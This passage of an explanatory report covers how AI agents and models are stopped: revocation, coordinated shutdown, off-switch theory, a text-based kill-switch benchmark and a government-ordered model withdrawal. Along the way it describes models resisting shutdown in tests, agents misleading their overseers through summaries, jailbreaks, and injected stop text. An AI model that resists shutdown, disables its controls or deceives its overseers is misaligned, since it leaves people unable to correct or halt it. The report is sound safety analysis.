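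*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea of planning compensation in advance to the "saga", a database pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga splits a long job into smaller steps, each with its own compensating step. *POLAR* (2026) describes a recent system, SagaLLM, that prepares the compensating steps when it plans an agent's work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Reverse order makes sense because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The pump maker, for example, would call off a delivery before cancelling the order it belongs to.

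Compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. If a sales agent has already promised some of the new bearings to a customer, returning them breaks that promise. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem and suggests classifying each action beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable. An agent would need explicit permission for the last kind. This is probably the most useful way to apply the distinction, because by the time of a stop it is too late to require approval for a payment already made.

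Few existing systems can do much of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found that rollback was the rarest capability, especially for external actions such as payments or deletions. Most of the systems also kept no record of which decisions had relied on a given piece of information. Such a record would help the pump maker, whose trouble began with one misplaced decimal point. To repair the damage fully, it has to find every order and e-mail that used the wrong figure, and correcting the stock file will not identify them.

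Some effects remain whatever the company does:

- Suppliers have seen the company's order volumes and prices.
- A supplier may have bought steel for the bearings or turned away another customer.
- If a recipient has already spent the money, a refund depends on its willingness and ability to pay.
- Deleted data is gone unless somebody kept a backup.
- The company still has to pay for the computing the agent used.

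### Authority that helpers inherit

Helper agents usually act on authority that the main agent has passed on. The purchasing manager might allow the main agent to spend $50,000 a day, and the main agent might let a helper read suppliers' e-mails but not pay anyone. Two of the security goals in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) are that each step can only narrow the authority, and that every privileged action should be traceable to a chain of delegation, so that the company can find out who authorised it.

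In a cascading revocation, cancelling one authority also cancels every authority derived from it. If the manager withdraws the main agent's permission to buy, the helpers' permissions should also lapse, but this happens only if the systems involved enforce the link between them. If the mail service checks only the helper's own credential, the helper can keep writing to suppliers after the main agent has lost its access.

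One way to enforce the link is to make each helper's credential depend on regular proof that its parent is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes such a scheme, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. If the proofs stop, the helper's authority expires within a known period. But the parent can malfunction while still sending valid proofs. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) therefore considers when a security problem in one agent should restrict the agents below it, even though nobody has revoked their credentials.

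*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a main agent signal its helpers to shut down whenever it shuts down. It also recommends time limits that end orphaned helpers, and caps on how many helpers can run and what they can use. The time limits are important because a main agent that has crashed can't signal its helpers.

Cascading revocation is fairly simple when each helper has one parent, but *VERA* (2026) points out that deciding what to revoke is much harder when a helper has several. Suppose the quotation helper also collects prices for the pump maker's repair department, under a different manager's authority. Shutting it down would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running could let it keep using the purchasing agent's authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose that the helper may continue only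 if the system explicitly transfers its work to an authority that is sufficient without the cancelled one. It could then finish the repair department's quotations but not send another e-mail about bearings.

### Coordinated shutdown

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, combines several of these measures in a design called coordinated shutdown. Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, intended it for testing AI systems, where the agents may be more dangerous than those a company would normally use. Most of the design applies equally well to a purchasing agent.

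While the agents run, the environment records all the work that each one starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions it uses. The agents cannot alter these records. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller uses them to find related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It must also disable any saved instructions or changed settings that could start the work again.

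Lu warns that stopping an agent can set off new activity. For example, a program might start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

An independent verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In an emergency, it should do this after the shutdown, so that checking does not delay the stop. People use its findings to decide whether the system can safely restart.

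Lu presents this as a design, does not report a test of it, and acknowledges several limits. Other services have to support cancellation and revocation. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks. The verifier can confirm only the conditions it checks. A shutdown may not be able to undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information that has already been sent out.

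Zhu and Wang give an example of how hard the verifier's job can be. An agent places a message in an outside service's queue and reserves something there. Its controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's credential and sees the program exit. All three observations are correct, but the service already has the message and can still complete the reservation. In the pump maker's case, a supplier's system could confirm an order for bearings after the purchasing agent has ended.

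Even a confirmed cancellation does not prove that all the work has stopped. Two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. Checking each service separately can also miss work, because two services can both have empty queues while a message is travelling between them.

Zhu and Wang therefore add a barrier at each service, which rejects any new action that relies on the cancelled authority, and they account for every message sent between services. Their system reports that the work has stopped only if this evidence is complete. If it finds live work, it reports that. If evidence is missing, it reports the result as "indeterminate", however long a service has been silent.

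In tests, cancelling the task did not stop an already scheduled action, and neither did cancelling the underlying authority alone. Adding a barrier at the receiving service as well caused the service to reject the action. The tests used no real outside providers, so they support the logic of the method more than its practicality. If a service offers no way to check or block pending work, the result would still be indeterminate.

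### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because it failed to stop an automated program quickly. The program was a conventional order router, not an AI agent, but the incident shows what can happen when staff have to work out a shutdown during an emergency. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

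The router received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the market. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so certain customer orders switched the routine back on. Power Peg should have stopped once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and had not retested the routine, so it kept sending orders.

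From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Over the next 45 minutes or so, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop new orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

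Knight stayed connected to the market while its technology team looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders began to activate it there as well.

The average cost of the delay was:

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second

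The loss did not build up evenly, and part of it depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. The average is still useful for judging how long staff should have to investigate. If Knight had followed a rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false, it would have lost about $307 million in that time at the average rate.

Halting the router did not put Knight in a safe state either, because the firm still had unwanted net positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short (sold without owning them). Knight still had to close these positions, which were the source of its loss.

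The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. According to the order, a second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server, and Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, and the team could have looked for the faulty server with the router switched off.

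## Stops that depend on the model's cooperation

Most of the measures described so far work whatever the model outputs. Once the pump maker revokes the payments credential, the payments service rejects the purchasing agent's instructions, even if the model produces a long argument for paying. If the purchasing manager instead types "stop ordering bearings" into the agent's task list, the instruction works only if the model reads it, puts it ahead of the original task and produces no more orders.

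This section groups stops by what enforces them, regardless of where the message comes from. An instruction from the agent's owner and a warning on a stranger's website both depend on how the model responds. Much of the theory concerns whether designers can build a system that responds reliably.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

Some AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, receive numerical rewards and learn to repeat the actions that were rewarded most. Interruptions can distort what they learn. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a point for each box it moves, and staff keep stopping it near a doorway. It gets few points there, so it learns to avoid the area, even though those boxes need moving as much as any others. If it could block the stop button, it might learn to do that too.

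*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analysed such learners. According to Perez's summary of the result, repeated interruptions can teach a learner either to avoid them or to seek them, and only some learning algorithms can be adapted to prevent this. These include "off-policy" methods, which can learn the value of the best course of action while the system is doing something else. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), these methods learn the same behaviour as they would have without interruptions, if the interruptions are not too frequent. The robot would still learn that the boxes by the doorway are worth moving.

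This solves a problem with training. It leaves open whether a capable system that can foresee its own shutdown will allow it.

### Why uncertainty makes an agent defer

The Off-Switch Game is a simple model of that choice. An agent considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent aims to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is.

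Suppose the purchasing agent is considering an order. It estimates a 70% chance that the order would gain the company $1,000 and a 30% chance that it would lose $2,000. The manager knows which is true. The expected values are:

- Order without asking: (0.7 × $1,000) − (0.3 × $2,000) = $100
- Switch off: $0
- Ask first: (0.7 × $1,000) + (0.3 × $0) = $700

Asking is worth $600 more than ordering at once, because the manager will block a bad order. If the agent is 99% sure that the order is good, asking is worth only $20 more ($990 against $970). If it is completely sure, asking gains nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that when the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be good or bad.

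Real managers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is still the best choice for the agent that is 70% sure, with a value of $570. For the agent that is 99% sure, asking is now worth $889, which is less than the $970 it expects from going ahead. It would defer only to a manager who was wrong less than about 2% of the time. (The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

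Sometimes an agent should not defer. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the same reasoning is dangerous when the agent is wrongly confident. On the night of the bearings orders, a misplaced decimal point could have made the purchasing agent almost certain that the company needed fifty thousand bearings. The agent would then have had very little reason to ask the manager, although the manager's answer mattered most in that situation.

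*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that an agent dealing with a fallible human will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

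In the model, the human's decision is also the agent's only source of further information. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. The purchasing agent, for example, could look through last year's orders instead of asking the manager.

### Useful agents and the shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent with goals of its own that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. In them, a "preference" is a pattern in the agent's choices and need not involve any feeling.

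The first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause the press. This holds under six conditions, most of which seem harmless. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and favour actions that make a preferred outcome more likely.

The second theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Imagine an agent that discovers up to five facts in either a short run, which shutdown cuts off, or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run. If its preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it must then prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short run, and three in a short run to two in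 a long run. There are 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other, so it may have a reason to interfere with the button.

The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it would sacrifice to keep running. Suppose the purchasing agent prefers saving the company $5,000 today and $5,000 tomorrow to saving $5,000 today and shutting down before tomorrow. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer saving $4,000 today and $7,000 tomorrow to saving $5,000 on both days. It must then prefer the $4,000 and $7,000 to saving $5,000 today and shutting down, so it would give up $1,000 today to be running tomorrow. Yet a purchasing agent needs patience, because otherwise it would never order parts ahead of time.

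To avoid these results, a designer has to build an agent that violates at least one of the theorems' conditions but is still useful. Thornley finds no condition that clearly allows this, but is exploring agents that cannot rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent might have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one became slightly more rewarding.

Developers could also penalise an agent for resisting a stop. But if the penalty is equivalent to $1 million, an agent that expects to gain $2 million by continuing still has reason to continue. Perez reports that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that no finite penalty can make disobedience always unacceptable. They would instead rank the stop command above every other objective, which works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. Thornley objects on more practical grounds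 to training an agent to dislike interfering with the button, because developers could not be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such results need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. He also argues that worry about shutdown has led to technical solutions that greatly reduce performance. His first point seems right about the theorems, which describe agents that meet certain conditions but do not establish how many real agents meet them.

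They also apply only to agents that can influence the button. Thornley contrasts these agents with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no information that anyone could shut it down and cannot prevent it, so its preferences don't affect whether it shuts down. Designers may find it easier to prevent an agent from influencing the button than to give the agent the right preferences about it.

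### An agent whose main goal is shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an agent the main goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as its second goal. An agent too weak to reach its off-switch would do the work instead, while one capable enough to be dangerous would shut itself down. The proposal deliberately creates an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown, which is one of the behaviours Thornley wants to avoid.

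The agent would run inside two sandboxes (isolated computing environments), one inside the other. Developers would make the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that the agent could use any worrying capability to escape it. They would place the off-switch between the two. If they were worried about unrestricted internet access, for example, they could create a web page that shuts the agent down after a single visit, and tell the agent about the page.

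Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who use this design would never create a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That system escapes and presses the off-switch immediately.
- The developers then stop creating stronger AI.

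The last assumption is about how people will behave, which engineering cannot guarantee. Conitzer notes that a company whose expensive new system keeps shutting itself down might be tempted to treat this as a fault and strengthen the inner sandbox. He also warns that a system might find its way to the switch only much later, after people have come to depend on it.

The third assumption is doubtful for current language models, because the goal in a model's instructions is only one influence on its output. A model trained to complete every objective might finish the useful work before shutting down, which could be too late. Conitzer proposes the design as an addition to other safety measures and warns against relying on it to build more powerful AI.

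### Text as an emergency stop

A website owner usually has no access to a malicious AI agent's model, program or servers, but does control the text that the agent reads on the site. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether such text could serve as an "external AI kill switch", a signal in an agent's surroundings that halts a harmful task already under way. Anyone who controls a web page or other material that the agent reads could deploy one. The stop still depends on the model's cooperation, even though the signal comes from outside.

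The KILLBENCH benchmark uses agents that browse simulated websites. It contains 550 harmful requests of eight kinds, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal data and scanning websites for vulnerabilities. The requests use ten known techniques for getting past a model's refusals. The stopping text appears on the second page of each run, so that any agent that has not already refused will see it.

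Researchers compared four texts meant to stop an AI agent. The first imitated an official system message ordering the agent to stop. The second, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead models to conclude that their task was unauthorised. The third was a legal notice banning automated visitors. The fourth was a mostly meaningless string of characters that a program had optimised to make a different model refuse.

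| Text on the page | Ordinary agent | Agent that also uses images | Agent told to ignore stop signals | "Uncensored" agent | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 57% | 70% | 16% | 39% | 22% |
| Imitation system message | 63% | 71% | 8% | 36% | 1% |
| Legal notice | 30% | 37% | 7% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0% | 48% |

The four middle columns show the share of agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the text, before doing anything harmful, excluding those that had already refused. The first three of these columns are averages over four models (GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6). The uncensored agent used a single open-weight model with its safety training removed.

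Results varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard stopped 98% of runs by the image-using agent on Grok-4.3, but only 1.3% of runs by the agent on Gemma 4 instructed to ignore stop signals. A website owner facing an unknown agent wouldn't know which case applied.

The last column shows how the texts affected 250 legitimate tasks, which the researchers ran only on GPT-5.2. Without any stopping text, the agent completed 79% of them. The imitation system message and the legal notice stopped almost all legitimate work, and even AutoGuard prevented nearly three-quarters of it. The optimised string disrupted legitimate work the least, but it also stopped very little misuse.

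Some agents may also have stopped for reasons other than the stopping text. When the page contained no such text, GPT-5.2 still ended 62% of the harmful runs by refusing. In the tests with text, it refused before reaching the text only about a quarter of the time, so some of the halts credited to the text might have happened anyway. However, when the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent stopped after encountering AutoGuard or the imitation system message, it cited the text in its written reasoning in at least 90% of cases.

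Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. They also describe their rates as upper limits, because real agents may never open the page that contains the text. If half of them opened it, a text that stopped 47% of the agents that read it (AutoGuard's average across all tests) would stop about 24% of all agents.

Text is therefore a weak basis for an emergency stop. Whoever runs a malicious agent can tell it to ignore such messages, and in these tests that alone cut AutoGuard's average from 57% to 16%. Developers also have good reason to train models to ignore commands hidden in web pages, because attackers use such commands to hijack agents. As this training improves, the stopping text is likely to become less effective. Even if an agent complies, its helpers may continue and payments it has already submitted may still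 go through.

The text may be the best option for a website owner who cannot tell agents from human visitors and does not know who is running them. If the owner can identify the agent's session, ending the session or blocking the account is more reliable, because neither depends on the model's cooperation. To limit disruption to legitimate agents, Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk data export tools. They regard the text as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated way to tell agents what they may do.

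### How often models resist

In controlled tests, some frontier models have interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down. Perez cautions that these tests use contrived dilemmas, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use. He contrasts them with *The Shadow Self* (2026), in which Chen and colleagues tested agents in realistic, benign scenarios. Resisting shutdown was among the rarer failures there, at 15.8%, compared with 26.0% for minimising effort. Perez thinks the more common problem is gradual drift into a violation, which *SafetyDrift* was built to detect.

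These findings weaken the assumption that an agent will resist its owner, but they don't justify relying on its cooperation, because an emergency stop is meant for when the agent is already behaving abnormally. Unconditional obedience is also unsafe, because the agent may obey an impostor.

### Keeping the controls out of reach

Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. For the pump maker, this means listing everything that the purchasing agent and its helpers can change, including through tools with wider permissions than their own. They should not be able to change the service that issues and revokes credentials, the automatic restart setting, the monitor or the logs. If the agent has administrator rights over the cloud account that contains these controls, the stop works only as long as the agent does not interfere with it.

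The agent can also influence the people who decide whether to stop it. If the manager's only evidence about the bearings is the agent's summary, a mistaken or misleading summary may lead her to let the agent continue. She should be able to check the orders and payments in records that the agent cannot edit.

Cooperation is still useful for an orderly shutdown, because the agent may be able to list and cancel its pending orders faster than staff can. If no payment is about to go out, the company could give the agent 30 seconds to do this, then cut off the model and revoke the credentials regardless of its reply. Staff would still have to check the agent's list against the suppliers' records.

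## Withdrawing one model from every platform that serves it

The pump maker can stop its own purchasing agent without asking anyone. If the model itself is dangerous, its developer may have to withdraw it from thousands of customers at once, including many it has never dealt with. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in this way in June 2026, three days after releasing them.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, under the Project Glasswing programme.

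### How customers reach a model

Customers could use Fable 5 by four main routes:

- Anthropic's own products, such as the Claude.ai chat service and the programming tool Claude Code.
- The Claude Platform, the interface through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's models.
- Cloud companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry all sold access to the model.
- Other companies' applications. GitHub (2026) offered Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot, which people use on GitHub's website, on their phones and inside several code editors.

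The cloud services differ in who operates them. AWS (2026) sold Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates, and through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles billing and login. Anthropic can presumably close the service it operates without AWS's help, but it had to ask AWS to close the model on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, similarly distinguishes Anthropic-managed from Google-managed versions on Google Cloud. A provider planning for an emergency needs to know who operates each version so that it knows whom to call.

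These companies and their customers can also make much narrower cuts than a full withdrawal:

- A user or group. Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot could limit Fable 5 to chosen staff, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, a copy of Microsoft's message to them. For Google's own Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe an anonymous label, generally available since November 2026, that resellers can attach to each end user's requests. Google can then trace a violation to one person, which helps it avoid penalising the reseller's whole project.
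- A customer. Copilot's business customers had to switch Fable 5 on before their staff could use it, and Google Cloud enabled it project by project.
- A region. AWS initially ran Fable 5 on Bedrock from Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and could have closed either. But a region is where the servers are. People in Sweden might still have been able to use the servers in Virginia.
- A capability. Anthropic's safeguards diverted risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and left the rest of Fable 5 available.
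- A model version. In a notice of 31 July, GitHub announced that it would retire six models from Copilot on 1 September. It suggested a replacement for each and kept one of them available to some individual subscribers.

GitHub's customers had a month to prepare for those retirements. Google Cloud lists 8 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5. An emergency withdrawal uses much the same controls, but without the notice period.

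### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export-control directive that cited national security and required Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The government has not published the directive or stated its exact legal basis.

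An Axios headline the next day, which Perez cites, gave Anthropic's deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic's accounts don't mention this figure. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as taking effect immediately and explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

Nationality is difficult to check because the information providers normally have doesn't reveal it. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing country, but both could be the same for a French engineer working in Ohio and her American colleagues. If the engineer uses the model through an application, the provider may see only the application's account. An anonymous user label like Google's wouldn't help either, because it distinguishes users without identifying them.

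One proposal for controlling advanced AI would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why this is harder for a finished model than for one still in training. Companies that rent computing to train a model are usually large and easy to identify, and they commit to long jobs. A finished model receives an extremely large number of small requests, many of them generated by software.

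In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower shutdown next time, but they would also mean collecting identity documents from very large numbers of people, most of whom will never be affected by an order. Anthropic said Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people.

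### How the withdrawal spread

The companies' notices give a rough timeline. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records the time of Anthropic's status notice. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026) do the same for AWS and Netlify, a web-hosting company that resells access to AI models.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the order | Event |
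|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | 0 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 22:51 | 1 h 30 min | The reported deadline passes, if it ran from receipt |
| 13 June, 00:50 | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic posts a notice covering Claude.ai and its programming interface |
| 13 June, 01:26 | 4 h 5 min | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions |
| 13 June, 08:25 | 11 h 4 min | Netlify reports that its customers' requests to Fable 5 are failing |

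These times show when each company posted a notice, and access may have ended earlier. They don't settle whether Anthropic met the deadline.

GitHub suspended Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot on 12 June. The evidence that Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also lost the model is indirect. Google Cloud's release notes list its arrival on 9 June but have no entry for its withdrawal over the next two weeks. But on 30 June Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so all three must have lost it.

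The withdrawal affected only the two models. AWS and GitHub told customers that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, were unaffected. Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry on 29 June, while the suspension was still in force (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026).

Netlify's case shows that withdrawing a model can stop a reseller from offering it without a separate order. Once the model was withdrawn, every request Netlify passed on failed. But its customers may have received errors for more than seven hours before they got an explanation. During that time, they could easily have mistaken the withdrawal for an ordinary fault and spent the night trying to fix it.

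Status notices are also poor evidence of whether a model is on or off, and a program that read only their labels would have been wrong about both AWS and Netlify. The copy of AWS's notice is labelled "N. Virginia", although its text covers all regions. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned.

### The dispute over the evidence

On 12 June, Anthropic complained that the government had only verbally described its evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said the evidence came from researchers at Amazon, a major seller of the model. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

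In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, even Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also argued that the technique had got past only a "safety margin". Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. Somebody can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic considered this much less serious than a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour and which nobody had found for Fable 5.

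If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have obtained the same help from a model that stayed online. The loss that a stop averts, L in the earlier calculation of when to stop, would have been close to zero, while every user lost access to the model. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

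However, the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, not what a more skilled attacker could have done with the same technique and a few more weeks. Most of the public evidence also comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its model back. The best outside support comes from researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has never published its side, so outsiders can't properly judge whether the stop was justified.

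### What changed before the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the model was slightly less useful when users got it back.

The models then returned in stages:

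1. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts their number at roughly 100.
2. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls in a letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders.
3. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on the Claude Platform and in its own products, with the cloud companies to follow "as quickly as possible".

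The cloud platforms restored Fable 5 quickly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes how a developer found the model working on Bedrock the same day, and GitHub announced on 1 July that it was back in Copilot. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

The model with fewer safeguards could come back first because it went to a hundred named organisations, which are much easier to vet than the general public. Anthropic had been forced to withdraw both models from everyone because it lacked information about their users.

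### Sending a stop to every platform

Most of the technology for withdrawing a model from every platform already exists. Ansari used evidence from four vendors to assess 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI models in use, verifying how people use them and enforcing rules on them. For 15 of these, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

That standard is easy to meet, because a provider can have the technology without a complete or reliable procedure for using it. Ansari finds the mechanisms ready only if the deployer cooperates and the users have limited skills and resources, and none adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a powerful state. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) can remove controls built into it, but controls that a platform applies from outside can survive. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second rater checked seven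 of them, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

The June withdrawal was fairly easy because it used outside controls and the platforms cooperated. To be ready for harder cases, a provider has to prepare several things.

Withdrawing a model from every platform first requires an inventory of its deployments. The inventory should record each deployment's platform, region and model version, who operates the servers, how to reach that operator at night, and how quickly a stop takes effect. Deployers need a similar list of their own agents. Google Cloud's Agent Registry, generally available since June 2026, is one such catalogue. In November, Google began a limited trial of a gateway that can also register and control agents running on other companies' clouds. A catalogue doesn't help with an unregistered agent whose traffic bypasses the gateway.

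The provider also needs to be able to prove that a stop order is genuine, or a forged e-mail could shut down a model used by millions. It can do this with a digital signature, which it creates with a secret key and each platform checks with a matching public key. If anyone alters the order, the check fails. The order should state exactly what to stop, where and from when. It should also carry a serial number, and platforms should reject any number they have already processed. Otherwise, someone could copy a genuine order from June and resend it after the model returns in July.

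Each platform then has to revoke access by refusing new requests, clearing any queued ones and ending those already running. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers queue requests to its Gemini models at a discount and aims to complete them within 24 hours. If a platform withdrew a model but left such a queue intact, the model could still be producing output the next day.

Finally, the provider needs to confirm that the model is off everywhere. Each platform should report when it began refusing requests and how many are still in progress. If a platform doesn't reply, the provider should treat the model as still running there. The provider should also send its own test requests through every region and interface. Bedrock alone offered Fable 5 in two regions and through two interfaces, so a failed request in Virginia would be little evidence that the model was off in Stockholm.

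### Leases for deployments that nobody can reach

Some deployments cannot receive a shutdown order, such as a model licensed to run on a customer's own servers in a factory or on a ship that is often offline. If the model needs a current lease to run, the provider can still stop it by refusing to renew the lease.

With a 24-hour lease, a deployment might contact the provider's lease service every 12 hours to request a new 24-hour permission. If the service refuses, the deployment stops immediately. If the deployment can't reach the service, it keeps trying until its current permission expires, then stops.

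Like the other controls, the program that enforces the lease must be out of the agent's reach. It also needs a clock that nobody on site can set back, since doing so could keep the permission from expiring.

The weakness of leases is delay. Suppose a provider withdraws a model that runs 1,000 agents. On well-connected platforms, 800 of them stop within a minute. Another 150 stop within an hour, because an employee has to act on the order by hand. The remaining 50 are offline and stop only when their 24-hour leases lapse. At worst, the activity after the order is:

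| Agents | Time until they stop | Agent-hours after the order | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 minute | 13 | 1% |
| 150 | 1 hour | 150 | 11% |
| 50 | 24 hours | 1,200 | 88% |
| 1,000 | | about 1,363 | 100% |

The provider could truthfully announce that 95% of the agents had stopped within an hour, even though the other 5% account for 88% of the remaining activity. If each of those 50 agents acts every ten seconds, they can take 432,000 actions before the last lease expires.

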